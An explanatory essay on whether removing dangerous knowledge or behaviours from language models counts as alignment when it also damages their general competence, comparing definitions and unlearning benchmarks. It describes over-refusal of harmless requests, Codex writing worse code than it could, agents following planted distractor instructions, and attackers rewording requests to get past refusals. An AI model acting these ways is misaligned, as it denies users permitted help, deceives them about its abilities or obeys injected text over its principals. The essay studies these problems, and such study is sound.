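# Does removing an AI model's bad behavior count as alignment if it damages the model's general competence?

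## What do these interventions do to a model, and what can they break?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text. Along with grammar, facts and reasoning, they acquire things their developers do not want, such as private details about real people, instructions for making weapons, or a tendency to produce insults. Developers have four main ways to remove or prevent such a target behavior. They can train the finished model further so that it loses the knowledge, train it to decline certain requests, alter its internal signals while it runs, or keep the relevant text out of its training data.

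Each method can also damage the model's general competence, meaning abilities the method wasn't meant to change, such as reasoning, unrelated knowledge and fluent writing. This damage makes it hard to tell whether an intervention has worked. A model that answers every question with gibberish would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers.

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to forget facts about people in a standard test set. When asked what one person's parents did for a living, the model then repeated the word "always" over and over. It scored 0.00 on three common measures of forgetting, where 0.00 means complete success. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a related problem. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but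 also useless.

### How a language model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

The computation runs through a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Training sets them in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains for non-specialists. During pretraining, developers feed the model a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction to make the right token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning then adjusts the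 same weights using a much smaller set of chosen examples, or rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones.

The weights hold, roughly, what the model has learned, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the intermediate results that each layer computes, as numbers, and passes to the next layer, so they change with every input.

Training does not sort a model's knowledge by topic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They trace the idea that a network can spread one concept across many units back to the 1980s. A model may therefore use the same weights to explain chemistry and to give a recipe for poison, so a change aimed at the recipe can also damage the explanation.

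### The four methods

Unlearning is further training that makes a finished model lose chosen knowledge or abilities. Developers pick a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and usually a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. The simplest technique, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, so that each step makes the answers in the forget set less probable. A variant that Li and colleagues describe adds ordinary training on the retain set, and the algorithm then minimizes

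average log P(forget-set answers) − λ × average log P(retain-set answers)

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer and λ sets how much retention counts. The forgetting half of this expression has no floor, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Training can go on pushing long after the answer has disappeared.

Refusal training also changes the weights, but its examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Developers may also reward refusals and penalize harmful answers. The model has to extend the pattern to requests it has never seen, and it may go too far and decline harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. OpenAI described a softer approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which bases training on whether the output is safe. The model can offer cautions, safer alternatives or partial information where it would once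 have refused.

Activation steering changes a model's activations as it generates text and leaves its weights unchanged. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) describes a common method. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in the target behavior, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences, and record the activations. They subtract one text's activations from the other's in each pair, then average the differences into a single list of numbers called the steering vector. At every new token, software adds this vector to the model's activations, so that an activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength of the steering.

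The earliest intervention is pretraining data filtering, in which developers remove documents that would teach the target behavior before pretraining begins. This affects the model's weights from the start of training. The method depends on finding nearly all of the relevant documents. If the model learns the behavior anyway, developers have to filter again and retrain, which is expensive.

### Ability and disposition, suppression and removal

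A model's abilities are what it can do, and its dispositions are what it tends to do with those abilities. Psychologists and computer scientists who test AI systems make the same distinction between capabilities and propensities, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives it a mathematical form. In its formulation, more of a capability never lowers the chance of succeeding at a task, but success becomes less likely when a propensity is above or below its ideal range.

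Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the chance of $500, although both may be able to calculate the averages. A tendency to refuse can likewise be too weak, so that a model helps with dangerous requests, or too strong, so that it turns away ordinary ones.

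An intervention can suppress an ability, which leaves it in the model but stops it from showing, or remove it entirely. In *Position*, a paper on limiting what AI systems can do, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to classify the methods. Steering can only suppress an ability because it leaves the weights unchanged. Refusal training also mostly suppresses abilities. Filtering and some kinds of unlearning are meant to remove them, though unlearned knowledge sometimes comes back.

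A model's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. The model may still answer a paraphrase, the same question in another language, or the original question after a little more training. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", argues for a much stricter standard. Under its definition, a model has unlearned part of its training data only if it is close to indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without that part. By that standard, much of what the field calls unlearning only suppresses knowledge, or scrambles the model's internal signals so that it becomes unreliable on one topic.

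Whether a loss is collateral depends on what the developer set out to remove, as well as on how far a score fell. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on worked math solutions that its developer had no right to use. If its skill at math came from those solutions, a model that had never seen them would lack the skill, so unlearning in the strict sense should remove it. The same loss of skill would be collateral damage if the developer had only wanted to stop the model from reciting the solutions.

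### Three models that give no harmful answers

Suppose a capable model tells anyone who asks how to make a virus more lethal. Three teams each modify a copy, and afterward none of the copies gives the explanation.

| | Asked how to make a virus more lethal | Asked for help with a tax form | What happened to the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Produces gibberish | Produces gibberish | Lost or buried, along with nearly everything else |
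| Model B | Gives a fluent but ignorant answer | Helps as before | Erased, and little else with it |
| Model C | Declines | Helps as before | Still present, but the model does not use it to do harm |

Unlearning or steering can produce Model A when applied too strongly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which presents a method meant to avoid this, notes that raising the learning rate or the weight on forgetting is an easy way to lower the score on the forget set, but often breaks the model. Model B is the aim of filtering and of most unlearning for safety. Its loss is narrow but may still matter, because vaccine developers also need dual-use knowledge about viruses, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. Model C is the aim of refusal training. It can still help the vaccine developer, but an attacker who finds the right wording or can retrain the weights may get the dangerous explanation out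 of it.

Real models fall between these cases. An unlearned model may resemble B but write slightly worse code, and a model that resembles C may also refuse to discuss flu shots. Which of the three counts as aligned depends on the definition of alignment. Telling them apart requires testing for more than harm.

### How evaluators measure competence

Researchers usually test a model's general competence before and after an intervention and compare the scores. They rely mainly on four kinds of measurement.

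MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions across 57 subjects, from law to virology. Each question has four options, so even a badly damaged model like A can score about 25% by guessing. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the highest legitimate score is around 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Leading companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores for new models, but researchers still use the exam to check whether an intervention has damaged a model, as in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

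An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide a complete loss of ability in one of them. If a model's score in a single subject fell from 90% to the guessing rate of 25%, and all subjects counted equally, the overall score would drop by just over one point. MMLU is also multiple choice, so it doesn't test whether a model can still write a paragraph, an objection that Macocco and colleagues raise against using it to check steered models.

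*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. The steps make it sensitive to small amounts of damage. If a problem takes five steps and any wrong step spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves about 95% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 77% (assuming errors are independent). But grade-school arithmetic is now easy for strong models, so one could lose much of its advanced mathematics without its score changing. Graders also usually check only the final number, so a muddled response can still pass if that number is correct.

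Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. *Forget What Comes Next* divides the original model's perplexity on 1,000 held-out passages by the unlearned model's. A ratio of 1 means no change, and anything lower means the unlearned model predicts ordinary text less well.

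Perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this weakness in the simple case of yes-or-no questions. By its formula, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident has a perplexity of about 1.60, while a model that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has a perplexity of about 1.53. Lower perplexity is better, so the less accurate model scores better, because the measure heavily penalizes the other model's confident mistakes.

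Perplexity has a second use, in which a separate model scores the text that the modified model writes. After a dozen repeats of "always", another "always" is very easy to predict, so the broken output from the start of this section could earn an excellent score. Macocco and colleagues warn of this and of the opposite error, where fluent writing in an unusual style can get a poor score.

Evaluators often use another language model to grade open-ended answers, a practice that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish. The judge may rate an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence, or compare two answers without being told which model wrote which. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), another unlearning paper, the judge compares the modified model with the original, and a win rate of 0.5 means the judge rates them equally good.

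A judge's verdict depends heavily on its instructions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the judge to check only for gibberish, such as garbled symbols, endless loops or word salad, so wrong answers and refusals pass. The choice of judge also affects the scores. Macocco and colleagues found that their judge was more generous than human raters about whether a text followed its instructions. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, it often returned no score for instruction-following because its safety training interfered.

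Refusals also complicate tests of knowledge. MMLU, for example, has a virology section. If the test requires a written reply and model C refuses one of the virology questions because it sounds dangerous, the grader marks the question wrong, just as it would for model B, which does not know the answer.

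## Is a model that can no longer misbehave aligned under the usual definitions?

Under most definitions, a model is not aligned just because it can no longer misbehave. Many researchers define alignment by what a system is trying to do, so removing an ability doesn't determine whether it is aligned. A model that produces only gibberish would count as aligned under a definition that considers only harmful actions, but not under one that also requires the model to be useful.

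The three models from the virus example illustrate these differences. Model A produces only gibberish, model B has lost the dangerous knowledge, and model C still has that knowledge but declines the request.

### What the model is trying to do

The best-known definition, from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), is that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano has in mind a hardworking but imperfect human assistant, who might buy apples thinking the employer likes them when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to do what the employer wanted. Knowing more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

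By the same reasoning, taking knowledge away makes an assistant worse at the job but no more aligned. The original model explained the virus to anyone who asked, and Model B still tries to but gets it wrong. The original may have been ignoring its developer's wishes or may have misread them, but in either case erasing its knowledge of virology doesn't change what it is trying to do.

The verdict also depends on who counts as the operator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which adopts Christiano's definition as the narrow technical sense of alignment, refers to what an AI's "designers/users" want. In the virus case, the attacker using the model wants its help, while the developer wants it to refuse.

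If the developer is the operator, Model C does best. Refusal training shifted its tendencies in the direction the developer chose. But a refusal is weak evidence of a motive, since C may only have learned which phrases to refuse. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximize it.

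The question may not make sense for Model A. Christiano notes that it becomes difficult to talk about alignment when an assistant has very little ability, for instance when it can't recognize or communicate with its operator. On that view, if an intervention leaves a model producing only gibberish, the model is neither aligned nor misaligned.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. It classifies harm the system didn't know it would cause as a mistake, and harm a user told it to cause as misuse. The virus recipe is mainly a misuse problem, so even a perfect fix for it would provide little evidence about whether the model is misaligned in this sense.

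These categories also allow a harm to be relabeled without being reduced. A model that knows two drugs are dangerous together and recommends them anyway is misaligned. If unlearning then erases its knowledge of pharmacology and it recommends the same two drugs out of ignorance, the recommendation counts as a mistake instead of misalignment, but the patient is no safer.

### A test that damage can switch off

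Motives are hard to measure. In 2021, OpenAI researchers studying Codex, an early model for writing computer code, proposed a test that relies on abilities and outputs instead. They call a model intent misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, and if it has two abilities:

- it could have given the preferred output;
- it could tell situations where the user wants one output from situations where the user wants the other.

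The researchers tried this on 158 programming problems. Before each problem they placed three solved examples, either correct or with subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, which showed that it was capable of better code. The gap was wider in larger models. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little, but the researchers assumed that they could easily fine-tune the model to recognize such an instruction. They concluded that Codex was misaligned because it continued the pattern in the examples when the user wanted working code.

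Now suppose a similar model solves 50% of problems after clean examples and 30% after buggy ones (the figures are invented). An unlearning run damages its programming ability so badly that it solves 10% in both cases. The user still wants correct code but gets bad code more often than before. Yet the model can no longer write the correct version, so it lacks the first ability and no longer counts as misaligned.

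Damaging the second ability has the same effect. A model might keep all its programming skill but lose the ability to tell whether a user wants correct code or more code like the examples. It would still copy bugs, but the test would no longer count this as misalignment.

This doesn't make either model aligned. The researchers offered sufficient conditions for misalignment, which means that any model meeting all of them is misaligned. They did not say that every misaligned model meets them, so a model that doesn't could still be misaligned.

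The test deliberately leaves out incompetence because its designers were looking for problems that will persist, and may get worse, as models become more capable. That makes sense for comparing a weak model with a stronger one, but it works poorly for comparing a model with a damaged copy of itself, because the damage lowers both the model's performance and the standard it is judged against. The researchers wrote that a fully aligned code model would always write the best code it was capable of, which a badly damaged model could also do.

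The definition limits this loophole because "capable" includes latent capacity, meaning an ability that the model has but does not show. A model counts as capable if a better prompt, direct changes to the network, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used would bring the ability out, as long as the method draws on something already in the model rather than teaching it something new. Success at another task that requires the same ability also counts as evidence.

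Suppressing a model's abilities therefore doesn't stop it from counting as misaligned. If a steering vector makes Model A talk gibberish, its weights are intact, and it could help with the tax form again as soon as someone removed the vector. Its abilities to do the task and to understand the request are both latent, so it still counts as misaligned. That would change only if the intervention destroyed one of those abilities. The researchers don't specify how much retraining is too much for an ability to count as latent, so the classification is unclear when knowledge comes back slowly.

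Taken literally, the test classifies Model C as misaligned with the attacker, because the attacker is the user and C understands the request, could fulfill it, and declines. This result is odd, since the developer presumably intended C to refuse. If the test used the developer's preferences instead of the user's, C would be giving the preferred output and would not count as misaligned.

Whether B counts as aligned then depends on what the developer wanted. B meets the developer's goal if that was only to remove the correct explanation, but not if it was to make B refuse. In that case B is misaligned, because it still tries to answer and a little fine-tuning could probably teach it to decline. This assumes B can recognize that the request is one to refuse, but it needs little knowledge of virology to understand "more lethal".

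### Judging by harm alone

Alignment researchers also use a broader term, impact alignment. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Model A easily meets this definition in a chat window, because it produces only gibberish, which nobody can use to build a weapon. It might not meet the definition if it were running a water pump, where gibberish commands could cause harm.

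The term belongs to a scheme in which impact alignment follows from two other properties:

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Intent alignment has a more technical meaning here than in Christiano's essay. An agent's behavioral objective is the goal its behavior suggests it is pursuing. The agent is intent aligned if perfect pursuit of that goal would involve no bad actions. It has capability robustness if it pursues the goal well even in situations unlike its training.

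The two properties together should produce harmless behavior, but a model can also be harmless without them. Model A, for example, has little or no capability robustness, and it is hard to say what goal its gibberish serves.

Model B does no harm on this topic because it lacks the competence to achieve a bad goal. Its behavior suggests that its goal is to answer every question, and an agent that pursued that goal perfectly would explain how to make the virus more lethal. Anything that restores B's competence, such as research papers pasted into the prompt, could make it dangerous again.

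Model C seems to have a better goal, something like helping unless the help would be dangerous. If an attacker finds wording that gets past its refusals, that is more naturally called a failure of robustness than of intent.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a general reason to be wary of judging alignment by outcomes: a misaligned system may happen to do no harm, and an aligned one may do harm by accident. Großmann compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its work might reasonably have counted as aligned. It would be strange to change that judgment decades later because transformers had contributed to a disaster.

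Großmann mainly criticizes inferring misalignment from harm, but inferring alignment from harmlessness has the same flaw. The proposed remedy is to define the goal in advance. A developer planning an intervention would decide beforehand whether the goal is a model that never explains the virus, or one that never explains it and can still do taxes. Model A meets only the first goal.

### Definitions that require usefulness

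Some researchers count incompetence as misalignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) describe this ideal, which they call Task Reliability, in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under it, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. They find the ideal in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. That paper called models misaligned for being untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. By this standard, Model A is about as misaligned as a model can be. Model B is slightly misaligned because it can't help the vaccine developer who needs the virology knowledge it lacks.

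Jha and colleagues contrast Task Reliability with Takeover Avoidance, under which a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Under this second ideal, the danger is competence that serves the wrong ends. A model that outputs gibberish optimizes for nothing, so it raises no concern. Breaking a model is therefore a loss under Task Reliability but possibly a gain under Takeover Avoidance. The two ideals also conflict in less extreme cases. Training a model to make fewer factual errors improves its Task Reliability, but researchers worried about takeover may object because it makes the model more competent.

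The same paper notes that "everything the system does is something we want" and "the system does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent, although the first sounds like a positive standard and the second like a negative one. A model that never outputs anything satisfies both, because it has done nothing to object to. To rule out such a model, a definition needs the converse, that the system does the things we want it to do, which makes usefulness part of the definition.

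The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes that requirement in his definition of success. His *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a scenario in which AI systems seize power nobody meant them to have. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, whether or not people use them. He calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and both together "victory".

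Carlsmith also distinguishes handling the alignment problem from solving it. Developers have handled the problem if they build superintelligent agents and stay safe but can't safely draw out the agents' main beneficial abilities. To solve it, they must stay safe, gain the benefits of superintelligence, and be able to draw out those abilities safely. Developers who only handle the problem can still get the benefits from another source, such as weaker AI systems. If they don't, the result is what Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

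Carlsmith is writing about loss of control to superintelligent agents, so applying his terms to today's models, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, extends them. In this extended sense, the developer of Model A has handled the problem but lost nearly all the benefits. The developer of Model C has come close to solving it, provided that the refusals hold. Model B is close to Model C if the lost virology is a minor benefit, and further away if vaccine research was one of the main reasons to build the model.

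Carlsmith's approach avoids the loophole in the Codex test, where damaging a model lowers the standard it has to meet. He measures Benefits against what a superintelligent AI could do for people, so destroying an agent's abilities increases the shortfall without lowering the standard. He also doesn't require the AI to have particular motives, as long as people can safely get the work done. Christiano, by contrast, defines alignment entirely by the AI's motives.

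### Measuring alignment and capability separately

If motives and abilities are different things, it should be possible to measure them separately. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) show how to do this for people who delegate decisions to machines. They require alignment and capability to be "orthogonal", meaning that any level of one can occur with any level of the other.

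To measure alignment, they compare preferences. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much someone wants it. Sourbut and colleagues rescale the person's function and the machine's so that differences in units don't matter, then measure the distance between them:

alignment = 1 − ½ × distance(person's utilities, machine's utilities)

Alignment is 1 if the two players have identical preferences and 0 if their preferences are opposite. Capability measures how well the machine does by its own preferences, from 0 for the worst result it could bring about to 1 for the best. The researchers prove that either measure can take any value while the other stays fixed.

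They illustrate the setting with self-driving cars that choose between the autobahn and a scenic beachfront road. In a simpler version, one passenger values the beachfront at 1 and the autobahn at 0. The car has either the same preferences or the opposite ones. An intervention then damages its route planner, so the car picks a road at random and its capability drops from 1 to 0.5. The passenger's average result is as follows.

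| | Planner works | Planner picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Car has the same preferences (alignment 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Car has opposite preferences (alignment 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

The damage helps the misaligned car's passenger and hurts the aligned car's passenger, but it doesn't change either car's alignment. Afterward the two cars behave identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching which roads they take.

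Sourbut and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much people can lose by delegating. For one person and one machine, it takes this form:

person's loss ≤ a × (1 − alignment) + b × (1 − capability)

Here a and b depend on the payoffs. The formula guarantees a small loss only when alignment and capability are both high. It gives an upper bound on the loss, so lower capability doesn't always mean a larger loss, as the misaligned car shows.

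The two measures are independent because the researchers defined them that way, which doesn't show that a developer can change one in a real neural network without disturbing the other. Comparisons between existing models offer some evidence that the two can at least vary separately. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) examined why some models score higher than others on a measure of task alignment. Capability explained 43% of the variation on GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, and 50% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39% on each, although the statistical support for it was weaker on GDPVal.

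*No More, No Less* (2026) found only a weak link between capability and task alignment in agents that work at a computer's command line. The researchers planted extra instructions, some of them distractors, where the agents would come across them. The most common failure was to carry out both the useful instruction and the distractor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the comparison but had relatively low task alignment, while the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was much closer to its capability.

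Both studies, though, compare different models rather than testing one model before and after an intervention. They support keeping two separate scores, but they don't show that unlearning or steering will change only one of them.

### Capability control as a goal of its own

Removing an ability may still be worthwhile even if it isn't alignment, and researchers have long called it capability control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the problem of controlling a powerful AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom's capability control methods include "stunting", which means limiting an AI's abilities or the information it can reach.

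By this division, filtering virology out of the training data is a mild form of stunting. Refusal training is closer to motivation selection, because it changes what the model does with knowledge it still has. Christiano similarly defines alignment as avoiding a difference in preferences between the AI and its operator, which excludes measures such as locking the AI in a secure box.

Bostrom anticipated the problem of collateral loss. According to the guide's summary of his view, it may be hard to stunt an AI enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, and a strong AI may infer a lot from very little information. The guide adds that such methods seem only to buy time, since someone less careful can build an unrestricted AI, but that this may be too pessimistic because a restricted AI could help people reach a more stable situation.

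Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to today's language models in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*. They separate capability control from alignment mainly because alignment depends on context. An aligned model should discuss some topics with a teacher that it wouldn't discuss with someone planning a crime, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, including under deliberate attack. For example, it would rule out detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, no matter who asked or why.

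A second, practical reason is that developers who treat capability control as a by-product of alignment may concentrate on training. Siddiqui and colleagues want limits in the training data, in the model itself, and in the software around it, which can block requests, outputs and actions. They think none of these is reliable on its own.

The three models rank differently under this goal. Model B succeeds if the erased knowledge stays erased. Model A also succeeds if its abilities have been removed, not just suppressed. Model C does best under Christiano's definition but falls short here, because an attacker who gets past its refusals can still access the knowledge.

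Researchers often attribute lost performance to alignment and call it part of an "alignment tax". Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that capability control causes most of these losses. They cite over-refusal, which they attribute to safety guardrails rather than to any weakness in following a user's intent. They acknowledge that developers usually pursue alignment and capability control in the same stage of training, which makes the source of a loss hard to isolate.

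Over-refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refuses to discuss flu shots has misjudged the context, and Siddiqui and colleagues treat judging context as part of alignment. They also classify refusal training as a method of capability control, so any harm it does counts as a harm of capability control almost by definition. A real test would require training one model only to follow intent and another only to respect fixed limits, then comparing what each lost.

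Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections to treating capability control separately from alignment. The first is that a fully aligned model would keep its own dangerous abilities in check, so nobody would need to restrict them. They reply that attackers can manipulate judgments that depend on context, and that fixed prohibitions provide a backstop when alignment fails. They add that relying only on changes to the model's weights risks more damage than spreading the controls across the three levels. The first part of the reply is convincing for current models, which attackers do manage to fool, but it is less convincing against the objection as stated, which is about a model whose alignment never fails.

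The other objection is that knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that nobody can remove the dangerous part without weakening general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making an ability harder to recover stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources. This is a good argument for attempting removal, but it leaves open how much the attempt will weaken general reasoning, which has to be tested experimentally.

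### Verdicts on the three models

The verdicts below are based on the developer's wishes wherever a definition refers to an operator or user. The last row covers capability control, which Siddiqui and colleagues regard as a different goal from alignment.

| Standard | Model A: gibberish | Model B: ignorant | Model C: declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: tries to do what the operator wants | The question may not apply | No more aligned than before | Probably aligned, though a refusal doesn't prove it |
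| Impact alignment: takes no bad actions | Aligned, in a chat window | Aligned on this topic | Aligned while refusals hold |
| Codex test: could have given the preferred output and could tell it was wanted | Misaligned if the abilities are buried; no verdict if they are gone | Misaligned if the developer wanted a refusal; otherwise no verdict | No verdict |
| Task Reliability, from Jha and colleagues: performs as competently as possible | Severely misaligned | Slightly misaligned | Aligned, apart from any over-refusal |
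| Carlsmith, extended to current models: safe, with the main benefits | Problem handled at great cost | Solved if the lost knowledge is minor | Solved while refusals hold |
| Siddiqui and colleagues: nobody can draw out the dangerous ability | Achieved if the ability is gone | Achieved if it stays erased | Not achieved |

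## What does unlearning take away besides its target?

Unlearning for safety aims to produce a model like Model B, which has lost its dangerous virology knowledge and little else. In most published experiments, it also weakens knowledge that nobody meant to remove. The extent of this damage depends heavily on the training objective, the quantity the algorithm tries to minimize.

### Three training objectives

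Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, minimizes

average log P(answer | question), over the forget set

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* why training a model against an answer so often wrecks the model. In a simple classifier, the push against an answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. That factor is 0.1 when the model gives the answer a 90% probability, and close to 1 when the probability is near zero. Training therefore pushes hardest against answers the model has already forgotten, and the push continues. In their experiments, the model's performance on other questions soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

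Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimizes

(2/β) × average log(1 + r^β), over the forget set

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, the multiplier drops to about 0.02 once an answer has become 100 times less likely, so training nearly leaves that answer alone. With β = 0.1 it is still 0.77 at the same point, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

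RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, acts on the model's activations instead of its answers. It minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

forget loss = average ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h is the activation at one layer of the model during unlearning, h₀ is the original model's activation at the same layer, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the method as driving the activations for hazardous text toward the random target while holding those for other text in place. *Forget What Comes Next* notes that this collapses the activations for all hazardous text to a single point. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whichever hazardous passage the model reads.

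Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe CUT, a method related to RMU that uses the same retain loss but pushes the model's activations in a less arbitrary direction. They find this direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism". They warn that unlearning will remove too little or too much if the forget set is badly chosen, and that a badly chosen direction may damage the model in unintended ways.

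### How the early benchmarks defined success

Three benchmarks from 2024 shaped how researchers judged unlearning methods. One of them, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on this material, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. Because the authors are fictional, researchers know the model learned about them only from the fine-tuning, and they can train a comparison model that has never seen the authors to be forgotten.

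TOFU's measure of forgetting starts from a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average P(wrong answers) / P(correct answer, reworded)

with the probabilities adjusted for the length of the answers. For one invented novelist, the correct answer was that she wrote historical fiction and a wrong one was that she wrote romance. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the comparison model. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means that the test cannot tell the two models apart. This standard can catch some broken models, because a model that has never heard of an author does not behave like one that has collapsed. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with gradient ascent, forget quality rose briefly and then fell.

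TOFU measures general competence with the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each for the remaining invented authors, real authors and facts about the world. A single low score reduces this mean sharply. If eight scores were 0.9 and one was 0.05, the ordinary average would be 0.81 but the harmonic mean would be 0.31. All four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried lowered the harmonic mean. Some models produced gibberish after two passes through the forget set, and one answer about an invented author's career trailed off into "running running running".

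WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An unlearning method succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls toward the guessing rate of 25% without much loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or MT-Bench, a test of conversation that another model grades. On a small open model called Zephyr-7B, the method CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and MMLU only from 58.5% to 57.0%. An older method, LLMU, lowered the biology score only to 59.5% but reduced MT-Bench from 7.33 to 1.00, so the model kept most of its hazardous biology knowledge and lost its ability to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

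*MUSE* (2024) tested unlearning on Harry Potter books and BBC News articles, using six criteria. Two concerned forgetting, namely whether the model could still recite the text and whether it could still answer questions about it. The other four were privacy leakage, performance on retained material, and whether the method could handle large forget sets and repeated requests. As *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) explains, MUSE scored retained knowledge by how closely the wording of the model's answers matched the correct ones.

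These benchmarks made it hard to present a ruined model as a success. But their questions are fixed in advance, so a model can lose a lot of knowledge that none of them tests.

### Knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, went looking for such losses. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

- it is a valid, well-formed question;
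- the original model answers it well;
- the unlearned model answers it badly;
- the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition is there to exclude knowledge that the developer meant to remove.

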